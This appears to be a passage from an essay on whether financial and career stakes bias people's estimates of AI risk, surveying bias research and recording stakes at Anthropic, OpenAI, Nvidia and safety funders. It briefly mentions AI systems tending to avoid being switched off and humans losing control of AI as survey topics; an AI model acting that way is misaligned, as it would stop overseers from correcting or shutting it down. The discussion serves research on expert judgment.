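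The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of their methods. The difference in results could have come from practices that these checks miss, such as comparing the drug with a weak rival or not publishing disappointing trials. Companies may also pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed. Some of these practices are deliberate strategy rather than motivated reasoning. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which suggests that financial interest affected how people described the data as well as which data they produced.

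The effect was far larger for passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

A drug trial has a protocol and a numerical result, while the author of a review decides which studies to trust and how to weigh them. That freedom may explain part of the difference between the drug and tobacco results. But tobacco companies could also pick authors who already agreed with them, and some authors may have written what they were paid to write. The 94% figure therefore combines influence, selection and strategic communication, and gives little indication of how much each contributed.

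A forecast of AI catastrophe leaves at least as much room for interpretation as a review of passive smoking. To repeat Barnes and Bero's study, researchers would collect many reviews of one question, such as whether chatbots help amateurs make biological weapons. People who didn't know who had written or funded each review would classify its conclusion, and the researchers would then look up the authors' ties to AI labs and to charities that fund safety work. The Cochrane method would require developers and outsiders to test the same models, and to register each test publicly before it began so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result.

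### Private behavior as a test of sincerity

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people suspected that Wall Street had knowingly sold bad mortgages. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used bankers' own housing decisions to check what they had believed. They compared the home purchases and sales of about 400 midlevel managers in securitization, the business of bundling mortgages into bonds, with those of financial analysts and lawyers who worked outside housing. Between 2004 and 2006, a manager who privately expected a crash should have sold a home, delayed buying one or moved somewhere cheaper.

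The average manager did none of this, and some groups were especially aggressive in buying more housing. Managers who were lying about the market would hardly have put their own savings into it, so this is strong evidence against strategic communication, at least among midlevel staff. It does not distinguish motivated reasoning from honest error, because managers would have bought houses in either case.

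In a preliminary version of their paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers, a sophisticated group outside securitization, did better in their own home transactions than securitization managers. The lawyers may have had clearer judgment because their careers did not depend on the boom, but they may also have known more about local property.

The sacrifices that Coxon and Kokotajlo made when they left their labs are evidence of the same kind, but a few resignations don't show what the remaining staff believe. A proper study would need records of private choices by many employees and by similar people elsewhere. Sales of lab shares could provide such a record for employees, though they may sell to buy a house or to spread risk. The fairest comparison is among colleagues who first became able to sell on the same date.

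Financial choices are a poor guide to beliefs about extinction, because no investment pays out afterward. Someone who expects a catastrophe might save little for retirement, but so might someone who expects AI to make everybody rich. People's private use of AI could reveal more about their beliefs on nearer dangers. If employees who call their company's AI agents safe will not give one access to their own bank accounts, they probably have doubts. Unlike home sales, such choices are not in public records, so researchers would have to rely on anonymous surveys or on volunteers who share their data.

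### How the public reads evidence about AI

A few studies have looked at AI directly, though they sampled the public rather than people with equity or careers in the field. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) showed Germans small tables of results and asked which of two options had performed better. In one table, 348 people were satisfied with how human clerks had handled their parking permits and 98 were not, while for an AI system the numbers were 202 and 41. The clerks had more satisfied customers, but the AI had the higher satisfaction rate, 83% to 78%. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, or the same numbers labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

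The researchers had first measured how each person felt about AI. With neutral labels, those feelings did not affect how well people read the parking table. When the labels mentioned AI, people whose attitudes strongly fitted the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and people whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The first study had 1,692 participants, and a second, with 2,464, found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome results made people less accurate, but welcome ones did not make them significantly more accurate. Views on whether the state should regulate AI more strictly had a much less consistent effect.

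These effects are large, but they describe people at the extremes of the attitude scale. Participants also found the tables difficult. Only 52% answered the parking question correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance, so many were probably guessing. Someone who cannot work out the answer may reasonably guess that the option they already trusted did better. Lab employees and AI researchers would calculate the rates easily, so the error might disappear. Testing them with Hemesath and Tepe's design would require material that experts find hard, such as an ambiguous safety evaluation that randomly names either their own company or a rival as the developer.

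Political loyalty is another possible stake. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI. They sorted the answers into four types of belief, from strong optimism to seeing AI as a serious threat. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that these beliefs matched existing party divisions and predicted which policies people wanted. Those who saw a threat favored slowing job losses, for instance by restricting automation, while optimists preferred retraining.

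That pattern is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because supporters of different parties may hold different jobs, trust different sources or start with different ideas about how companies behave. A stronger test would be to repeat Thaler's experiment on political news, using questions about AI and jobs.

### When liking a technology lowers its apparent risk

A person's feelings about AI can affect several judgments at once. Psychologists call it the affect heuristic when people rely on a general feeling of liking or dislike instead of assessing each question separately. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the reverse. But actual risks and benefits often rise together. Powerful drugs tend to have serious side effects, and society has little reason to tolerate a dangerous technology that has no benefits.

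In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested how people's judgments of risk and benefit are linked. In one experiment, they gave some participants less time to analyze their answers, and the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger. In another, participants read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Many of those who read that its benefits were high then rated its risks lower, although they had read nothing about its risks.

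By this standard, Huang's enthusiasm for AI, paired with his 0% estimate of doom, is a warning sign, as is a critic's belief that AI is both useless and dangerous. Amodei, who expects cures but thinks catastrophe is possible, does not fit the pattern. But an inverse link between risk and benefit can also be correct. An unreliable AI system is less useful and more dangerous than a reliable one, so someone who expects engineers to make AI reliable soon has good reason to expect more benefit and less risk. Some people may also subtract the harms when asked about benefits. And someone who doesn't fit the pattern can still be biased, as critics say Amodei is.

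The second experiment suggests a better test for AI. Researchers could tell participants that a model had made an important medical discovery, and then ask about the chance of losing control of such systems. People who reason about capability should become slightly more worried, because a more capable system can do more damage, while people who rely on their feelings should become less worried. The news would have to be about the model's power and not its reliability, because evidence of reliability could sensibly reduce worry.

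### Applying these sizes to AI forecasts

Standard deviations can be roughly translated into odds. Suppose two-thirds of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 20%, a range of about two standard deviations. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1:4 across that range, a factor of about 25, so each standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 5. The debaters' gap of a quarter of a standard deviation would then multiply the odds by 1.5, and the average laboratory gap of 0.87 standard deviations would multiply them by about 4.

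If people without a stake would say 5%, the debaters' figure implies that two opposed groups would say about 4% and 6%, and the laboratory figure implies about 2.5% and nearly 10%. Both gaps are much smaller than the gap between an expert who says 1% and one who says 20%. The calculation assumes that bias grows in proportion to the spread of opinion, which no experiment has checked for AI, but investigators can compare its results with real data.

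The true effect could be larger for AI. The debaters had held their positions for 15 minutes, while a lab employee or safety campaigner may argue one side for a decade, with a fortune or a career at stake. Complexity probably adds to the problem, since AI comes with more background information than most subjects. In an experiment on wage bargaining, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that giving people more background information about a dispute made their views of a fair outcome more self-serving.

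When feedback is slow, people lose one way of correcting their bias. Babcock and her coauthors thought that people in lawsuits could discover their own bias only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than they expected, and that even then they might blame the judges. AI forecasters can be wrong for years without having to admit it, because they have had no outcome to check their predictions about catastrophe against, and each side can dispute the outcome on smaller questions, such as whether a model's misbehavior in a test counts as a real warning.

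Other considerations suggest a smaller effect. The mock lawsuit experiment found a weaker effect when it was repeated, and the debaters showed far less bias than laboratory subjects. All these experiments also gave people a side to represent, whereas most AI lab employees write code and never argue about extinction in public. If arguing biases people more than belonging to a group does, as Little and Nunnari suggest, someone with a few shares and no public role may be less biased than a student who has just spent ten minutes as a mock lawyer.

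A reasonable starting assumption is that opposing stakes make one group's odds 1.5 to 4 times the other's. The lower figure suits ordinary employees, and the higher one suits executives, campaigners and others who defend a position for a living. If the groups differ by much more than that, with estimates of 1% and 20% for example, selection or different starting beliefs probably account for most of the gap.

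## Recording who has what at stake

To find out whether people in the AI debate are as biased as the students and debaters in these experiments, an investigator needs to know what each of them stands to gain or lose. The investigator should record this before reading what anyone thinks about AI, because otherwise they will probably search hardest for the interests of people they disagree with.

### What each entry should contain

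Each entry should describe one stake, so a person with shares, a salary and a book contract would have three entries. The type of stake matters because news affects each type differently. A share changes in value every day, while a salary stays the same until the employer cuts the pay or eliminates the job. An option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, can become worthless when the share price falls by only a third. The record should also include grants, consulting fees, the hope of a future job, and status, even though status can't be priced.

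The size of a stake should be relative to the person's wealth. A rough measure is

exposure = (value of the stake × fraction lost if the rival view prevails) ÷ total wealth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict regulation would cut the price of AI shares by 20%. An engineer with $5 million, including $4 million in a lab's shares, would lose $800,000, or 16% of their wealth. A professor with a $500,000 pension, a tenth of it in AI companies, would lose $10,000, or 2%. Suppose instead that the public stopped worrying about AI, and a safety researcher with $100,000 in savings lost a grant-funded salary of $120,000 a year. Six months without work would cost the researcher $60,000, or 60% of their wealth. The engineer would lose the most money, but the safety researcher would lose the largest share of their wealth. Bias may not grow with either figure, since the debaters became biased with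 no money at stake.

The record should also include the date when the person acquired the stake, because the best tests compare the person's views before and after it. For equity, it should include both the date when the company promised the shares and the date when they arrived, since an employee can start hoping for a high price as soon as the company makes the promise. It should also include whether the person can sell, because someone who must wait depends on what investors will think of the company later, unlike someone who has already sold.

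Finally, each entry needs a source. Sworn testimony and securities filings deserve the most trust because lying in them is illegal. Company statements come next, then press reports based on unnamed people. If no source gives a figure, the entry should be "unknown" rather than zero.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 put its leaders' stakes on the public record. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, took the figures from the ownership table in the company's October filing. Each of the seven co-founders held between 232 and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. The counts include options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares on set dates. Daniela Amodei's count also includes shares that belong to her spouse, so the record should cover households as well as individuals. Dario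 Amodei votes another 4.6 million shares that he can no longer profit from, because they are now in donor-advised funds, whose money has to go to charity.

Anthropic (2026) announced an offer price of $83 a share and said that existing holders were selling 23,648,646 shares. Each co-founder sold 3,378,378 shares, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The seven co-founders' sales add up to exactly the total Anthropic announced, so nobody else sold existing shares in the offering itself. Each founder received about $280 million and kept shares worth about $20 billion.

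Dario Amodei's salary hardly matters beside his holding in Anthropic. He received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). A 1% change in Anthropic's share price now changes the value of his holding by about $200 million, more than ten times what he received that year.

Dollar values go out of date quickly, so the record should give the number of shares. At the $58.90 a share that private investors paid in the spring, 237 million shares were worth $14 billion. They were worth $26 billion at the first public trade, at $111.50 a share, and about $19 billion five days later. Estimates of the whole company's value also differ. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put it at $1.5 trillion, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s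 $81 billion IPO*, put it at about $1.1 trillion at a slightly higher share price. The two probably counted different sets of shares.

The public record has much less information about ordinary employees. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a reported total of $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, an average of $44 million. If that total includes the seven founders' $142 billion, the average for everyone else is $17 million. Neither average belongs in an individual's entry, because an early engineer may own a hundred times as much as a recent recruit.

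Novaknown reports that Anthropic's eight officers and directors must disclose their trades, but employees and consultants need not. Employees could sell 10% of their restricted shares from the first trade, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results. Two colleagues with identical grants may therefore have very different stakes by now, and no public document would show the difference. Lichtenberg notes that the filing does not give the size of Benjamin Mann's stake, although Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began and often appears in the press as a co-founder.

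### The 80% pledge and the disinterested trustees

The seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the pledges are not legally binding, so the record should list these shares as pledged but still owned. A founder who gave away the full 80% would still have about 47 million shares, worth almost $4 billion at the offer price.

The pledge also doesn't remove the founders' interest in the shares they plan to give away. Someone who wants to pay for medical research with Anthropic stock has a reason to hope the price stays high, and perhaps to believe things that would keep it high. Jettinghoff's experiments suggest that a moral motive can bias judgment too.

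The founders would not lose control of the company by giving away shares either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a special share, owned jointly by the founders, that has 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how to cast that vote. People may value running an important company as much as owning it, so control should be recorded separately from ownership.

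Anthropic has tried to give some control to people with no financial stake in the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees hold no equity in the company. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers relatives' shares or later jobs. Novaknown reported that funds tracking MSCI's stock indexes would have to buy Anthropic shares at the end of November, so a trustee with an ordinary pension may now own a little of the company indirectly.

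Trust-elected directors can own shares. One of them, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the offer price, for about $5 million. This is an unusually good entry for an investigator because it has an exact date, size and price. If Liddell had spoken often about AI risk both before and after November 2026, anyone could compare the two sets of statements.

### OpenAI, through court records and share sales

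Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had applied confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares. Much of what the public knows about its leaders' stakes comes instead from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Newsday (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the court he owned a stake worth nearly $30 billion and had invested none of his own money. The stake was about 3.5% of the company, which was valued at $852 billion at the time.

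Brockman also has stakes in two startups backed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. Listing only his OpenAI shares would omit a financial reason to stay on good terms with Altman. Musk's lawyer asked Brockman whether holding such a large stake in OpenAI breached a duty to humanity, and Brockman said no. Musk owns a competing AI company, so he needs an entry too.

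Altman has repeatedly denied owning any OpenAI equity, as the Miami Herald noted in its coverage of the trial, but he still has other interests in the company's success. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the planned listing to draw attention to possible conflicts with his many personal investments. OpenAI's growth could raise the value of a startup that does business with it, including Altman's share of that startup. He also has a great deal of status that depends on OpenAI's success.

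Sales of employee shares provide some evidence of what lower-ranking employees have at stake. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, together about a third of the total. The others sold roughly $8 million each on average. The company and the buyers know who sold, but the public doesn't.

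When OpenAI was preparing that sale, Fortune (2025) reported that only people with at least two years at the company could take part. Employees who joined just before and just after the cutoff probably had similar jobs and saw the same models, but only the earlier group could sell shares. If OpenAI's staff answered a confidential survey, researchers could check whether the two groups came to judge AI differently.

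### Investors, chipmakers and open-weight developers

Some companies have a stake in a lab that also competes with them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing projected Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock after the listing and Google 13.7%. Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as simultaneously its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. A Google DeepMind employee who owns Google shares therefore gains a little when Anthropic does well, even if Anthropic is taking DeepMind's customers.

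Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pretax gains on its Anthropic holding, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. A slowdown in AI development could reduce both the value of that investment and those sales.

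Nvidia sells to much of the industry, so it has more at stake in whether the labs all keep spending than in which one wins. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. A belief that AI is too dangerous to expand would threaten a large part of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has been publicly listed since 1999, so an investigator can trace co-founder Jensen Huang's holdings through decades of filings.

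Open-weight developers publish their models' files so that anyone can run or change them. They have the most to lose from rules against releasing powerful models, since nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. But Mills notes that some people consider open models safer, and that closed labs worry about losing customers to them. An open-weight developer may therefore want the public to worry about a few companies controlling AI, but not about AI being widely available.

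Users of open models also have interests. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect of the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to expand AI safely, partly through open models. Palantir builds software around other companies' models, so cheap open ones could lower its costs. Krishnaswamy therefore has a possible motive for his view, though the view is also common among engineers with no such interest.

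### People who warn

AI safety organizations depend heavily on a few donors, some of whom have invested in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded work on AI risk for many years. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026) names him among Anthropic's early investors. In 2021, Anthropic listed Tallinn as the lead investor in its first large funding round and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as a participant. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have provided most of the money for Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research called Open Philanthropy until 2025. For each donor, the record should show how much AI stock they still own and whether profits from it go to them or to charity.

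Grant recipients can therefore have conflicting stakes. A researcher's field may attract more money when people fear AI, but the donor may have more to give when AI companies prosper. Mills reports that independent safety groups face distrust partly because AI researchers share a small pool of investors and funders, and partly because some groups that test models have close ties to the companies that make them. A group that needs a lab's permission to test its models also has a reason to stay on good terms with that lab, whatever the group thinks of AI.

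The founders' pledges could make this dependence much stronger. The pledged 80% of their combined $142 billion is about $114 billion. If only 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive more than $1 billion, so a safety group that owns no Anthropic shares may still benefit from a high share price. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

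OpenAI's nonprofit parent is in a similar position. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those grants equaled about one four-thousandth of its holdings, so most of the money it might give away is still unspent. The record should therefore include grants a person has received, has applied for or could reasonably expect.

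Some people who warn about AI also earn income or status from doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, the same year that Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which dismisses much of the excitement about AI. Both pairs can sell more books and get more speaking invitations if their side gains ground. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs the AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting rapid and dangerous progress. Much of that work would lose its purpose if AI progress stalled.

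Fees and royalties are easy to record if people disclose them, but reputational stakes are harder. One rough measure is the fraction of a person's writing over the past five years that would lose most of its value if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. A professor with one paper on AI risk and forty on databases would lose much less by changing their mind than someone who predicts disaster, or rules it out, in every article.

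### University research and disclosure

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of research. Among the computer science professors at four leading North American universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The study showed that such ties were common, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may have chosen to fund professors whose work they already liked. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the industry has changed so much since.

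AI researchers have some rules on disclosure. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, instructs authors in its paper template to declare who funded the work and any related financial interests outside it. The template hides this statement from reviewers to keep the authors anonymous, and shows it only in the final version, where readers can take any conflict of interest into account. Reviewers therefore decide whether to accept a paper without seeing this information.

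Conflict-of-interest statements show that a tie exists, but often leave out the amount and the date it began. They also cover papers, while many of the most influential judgments about AI risk appear in interviews, blog posts and testimony to legislators. Medicine offers a better model. In the United States, makers of drugs and medical devices must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a searchable database called Open Payments. AI companies could publish similar lists of their grants, consulting fees and gifts of computing time, and charities that fund safety research could do the same for the people they support.

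### Which way a stake pushes

Even a complete record of who has what at stake would not show whether Dario Amodei's $20 billion gives him an incentive to raise fears about AI or to calm them. A warning about AI might raise Anthropic's value by suggesting that its models are powerful. It might also lower that value by inviting strict rules, unless those rules hurt Anthropic's rivals more.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning raises a lab's share price by 3% if no new rules follow and lowers it by 15% if they do. A founder with shares in the lab can expect to gain from warning only if the chance of new rules is below one in six. A founder who puts that chance at 10% expects a gain of 1.2%, and one who puts it at 30% expects a loss of 2.4%. If the rules would instead shut out smaller competitors and raise the lab's share price by 5%, the founder gains whether or not they follow.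 The same shares can therefore give founders a financial reason to make opposite claims, depending on political forecasts that they may never have shared with anyone.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's financial interests favor emphasizing AI risk or downplaying it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's filing for investors mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". This suggests that Anthropic expected talk of catastrophe to put investors off, not attract them as some critics think, although lawyers shape these filings and usually prefer dull language. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did the same. A company would take that position if it wanted to restrain its rivals, but also if it honestly believed that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

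The direction of a person's incentive is often clearer when the claim is more specific. For example, almost any lab employee with shares gains if people believe the company's newest model is safe enough to sell. The following table gives a predicted direction for some typical cases. An investigator should preregister a table like this before looking at anyone's views.

| Stakeholder | Claim | Predicted error in the probability they give |
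|---|---|---|
| Lab employee with unsold shares | The lab's newest model is safe to release | Too high |
| Lab employee with unsold shares | AI will cause an existential catastrophe | Unclear |
| Nvidia executive | Slowing AI development would prevent serious harm | Too low |
| Open-weight developer | Criminals will do great damage with published models | Too low |
| Safety researcher on grants | AI will cause an existential catastrophe | Too high |
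| Safety researcher whose donor owns Anthropic shares | Anthropic is more careful than its rivals | Too high |
| Professor with a grant from an AI company | Company funding distorts AI research | Too low |
| Author of a book dismissing AI | AI will help cure a major disease within ten years | Too low |

Where the table says "unclear", the investigator should not count any answer as evidence that the stake caused bias. This rules out the popular accusation that lab employees' shares explain their views on extinction, until someone can say in which direction owning shares would bias those views. Some of the other predictions are disputable too. For example, a safety researcher might have a reason to keep their estimates moderate if they fear that very high ones would make donors give up hope.

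### A survey question for everyone else

Public records cover founders, directors and a few witnesses in lawsuits, but most of the people who build AI or study its dangers appear in none of them. Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% is public, for example, but ordinary employees at Anthropic do not have to disclose what they own. To link stakes to risk estimates for many people, researchers would have to ask them in confidence. A suitable question would be:

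> Suppose the value of all AI companies fell by half tomorrow. About what share of your household's wealth, including shares and options you have not yet received, would you lose? (None; under 5%; 5–15%; 15–30%; over 30%; prefer not to say)

If people report the value of their shares in broad ranges, they are harder to identify and don't have to look up the exact value. Researchers would also need to ask when each person first received equity, whether they can sell it now, and how much of their income comes from grants for work on AI risk.

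A further question would help with the problem of direction:

> If most people came to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, would your household be better off, worse off or about the same?

A motive can affect people's judgment only through what they think is good for them, so their own answers are more useful than an outsider's theory about share prices. Some may not have thought about it or may prefer not to admit it, and many will probably answer "about the same." But if employees who expect to be worse off give lower probabilities of catastrophe than colleagues who expect to be better off, that would be much better evidence of motivated reasoning than anything in a securities filing.

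The survey should ask people for the probability of catastrophe, with a definition and a date, before it mentions money, because thinking about their shares could change their answers. Researchers could reverse the order for a random half of the sample to measure that effect. They would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the debaters', a quarter of a standard deviation. An organization with no ties to the labs or safety donors should keep the answers and report how many people in each group refused to answer, since those with the largest stakes may be the least willing to reveal them.

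## Comparing lab employees with academics

Surveys of AI researchers usually record respondents' employers but not their investments, so anyone using them to look for bias has to treat employment as a proxy for financial stake. The proxy is rough, because a professor may own Nvidia shares and a new lab employee may not have received equity yet. Comparing the two groups' forecasts of AI progress would be more informative than comparing their estimates of existential catastrophe. Lab employees with shares gain when people expect rapid progress, so biased employees should forecast faster progress than academics do, whereas owning shares could bias estimates of catastrophe in either direction.

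### Asking for the probability of catastrophe

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts had contacted about 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded, according to the *FAQ* about its methods.

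Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version asked for the probability that AI advances would cause this, another added a limit of 100 years, and another asked only about cases where humans could not control AI. The median answer was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two, although a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than one caused by AI in any way. No individual was inconsistent, because different people answered each version. Still, the change of wording doubled the median, a larger effect than many personal stakes in AI would have.

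AI Impacts compared researchers in industry with those in academia, and both groups had medians of at least 5%. The groups could still differ considerably, because so many people answered exactly 5% that the 45th percentile of all answers was also 5%. If the answers from industry followed the same pattern, nearly one industry researcher in twenty could have moved from above 5% to below it without changing the median. "Industry" also covers far more than the AI labs, including people who build recommendation systems for shops or fraud detectors for banks.

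The next survey was conducted in 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander reports that over half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The median was therefore at least 10%, compared with 5% on most versions of the question a year earlier. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, so the survey provides good evidence about academics but little evidence about lab employees.

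### Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London got a seemingly opposite result when they asked a different question. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, in what was then the largest survey of its kind, and one question was "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted the 3,718 answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3.4% named existential risk, and the share was about the same in industry and academia. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

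Karanam calls this a "clear corrective to the media hype" about extinction. But respondents to this question named their greatest worry rather than estimating a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. So the two surveys are compatible, and neither shows that the other's respondents were biased.

The similarity between industry and academia is more informative here than in the AI Impacts survey, because it doesn't depend on a median. If 700 of the answers came from industry and 3,000 from academia, for example, the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2 percentage points, such as 3% versus 5%. But probably few of the industry researchers worked at the leading labs.

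The same answers could support a better test of motivated reasoning. About 3.2% of respondents worried most about companies developing AI for profit, and 2.1% about the power and behavior of large technology companies. If industry researchers raised those worries much less often than academics, but worried just as much about misinformation, general optimism about AI would not explain the difference. Working in industry might have changed their views, but people who worry less about companies may also be more likely to take jobs there.

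Differences in knowledge of AI safety also complicate comparisons between lab employees and academics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many knew little about the field's main ideas. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. If lab employees hear more about these ideas at work, they may worry more than academics for reasons unrelated to money. But people can also avoid reading about a danger they would rather not believe in, so ignorance may itself result from motivated reasoning.

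### A divide in interviews

The clearest difference between lab staff and academics comes from a small set of interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of those who felt little concern were academics.

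The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often thought that it would take fundamental breakthroughs. This is the direction that a financial stake predicts, since a lab's shares are worth more if such systems are close. The interviewees themselves offered several explanations:

- **Better information:** One researcher said that people inside the labs had watched AI improve for years and had seen one argument for its limits after another turn out false.
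- **Selection:** Some lab researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs.
- **Strategic communication:** Skeptics said that labs have investors to impress and therefore a reason to exaggerate.

Academics have stakes of their own, so they are not a neutral baseline. One academic said that colleagues who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought that academics feared losing funding. If the two groups disagree, the cause may be pressure on lab employees to believe the idea or pressure on academics to doubt it.

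With so few people, even a wide divide could be due to chance. Suppose, with invented counts, that six of the seven lab researchers and three of the nine academics had called the path clear. If employers made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. The sample was also not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and contacts, some of them from a training program for AI safety researchers. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sort participants' positions for the charts. A second person who did not know where anyone worked could have checked that sorting. The interviews are more useful for the explanations participants gave than for measuring the divide.

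### Why the largest panel found so little difference

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions. Its panel answers a survey about AI roughly every month. The experts in the first three surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. These rewards give them a reason to say what they really think, which most earlier surveys did not offer.

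Murphy and colleagues selected 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress, such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030. They compared each pair of four expert groups on every forecast, making 408 comparisons (68 forecasts × 6 pairs). Of the differences, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. They concluded that this was similar to what chance would produce, and that the result casts doubt on the popular belief that AI company employees expect faster progress than others.

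At the 5% level, chance alone should produce about 20 significant differences in 408 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the standard deviation would be √(408 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. The actual count of 32 would then be 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number, and a count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

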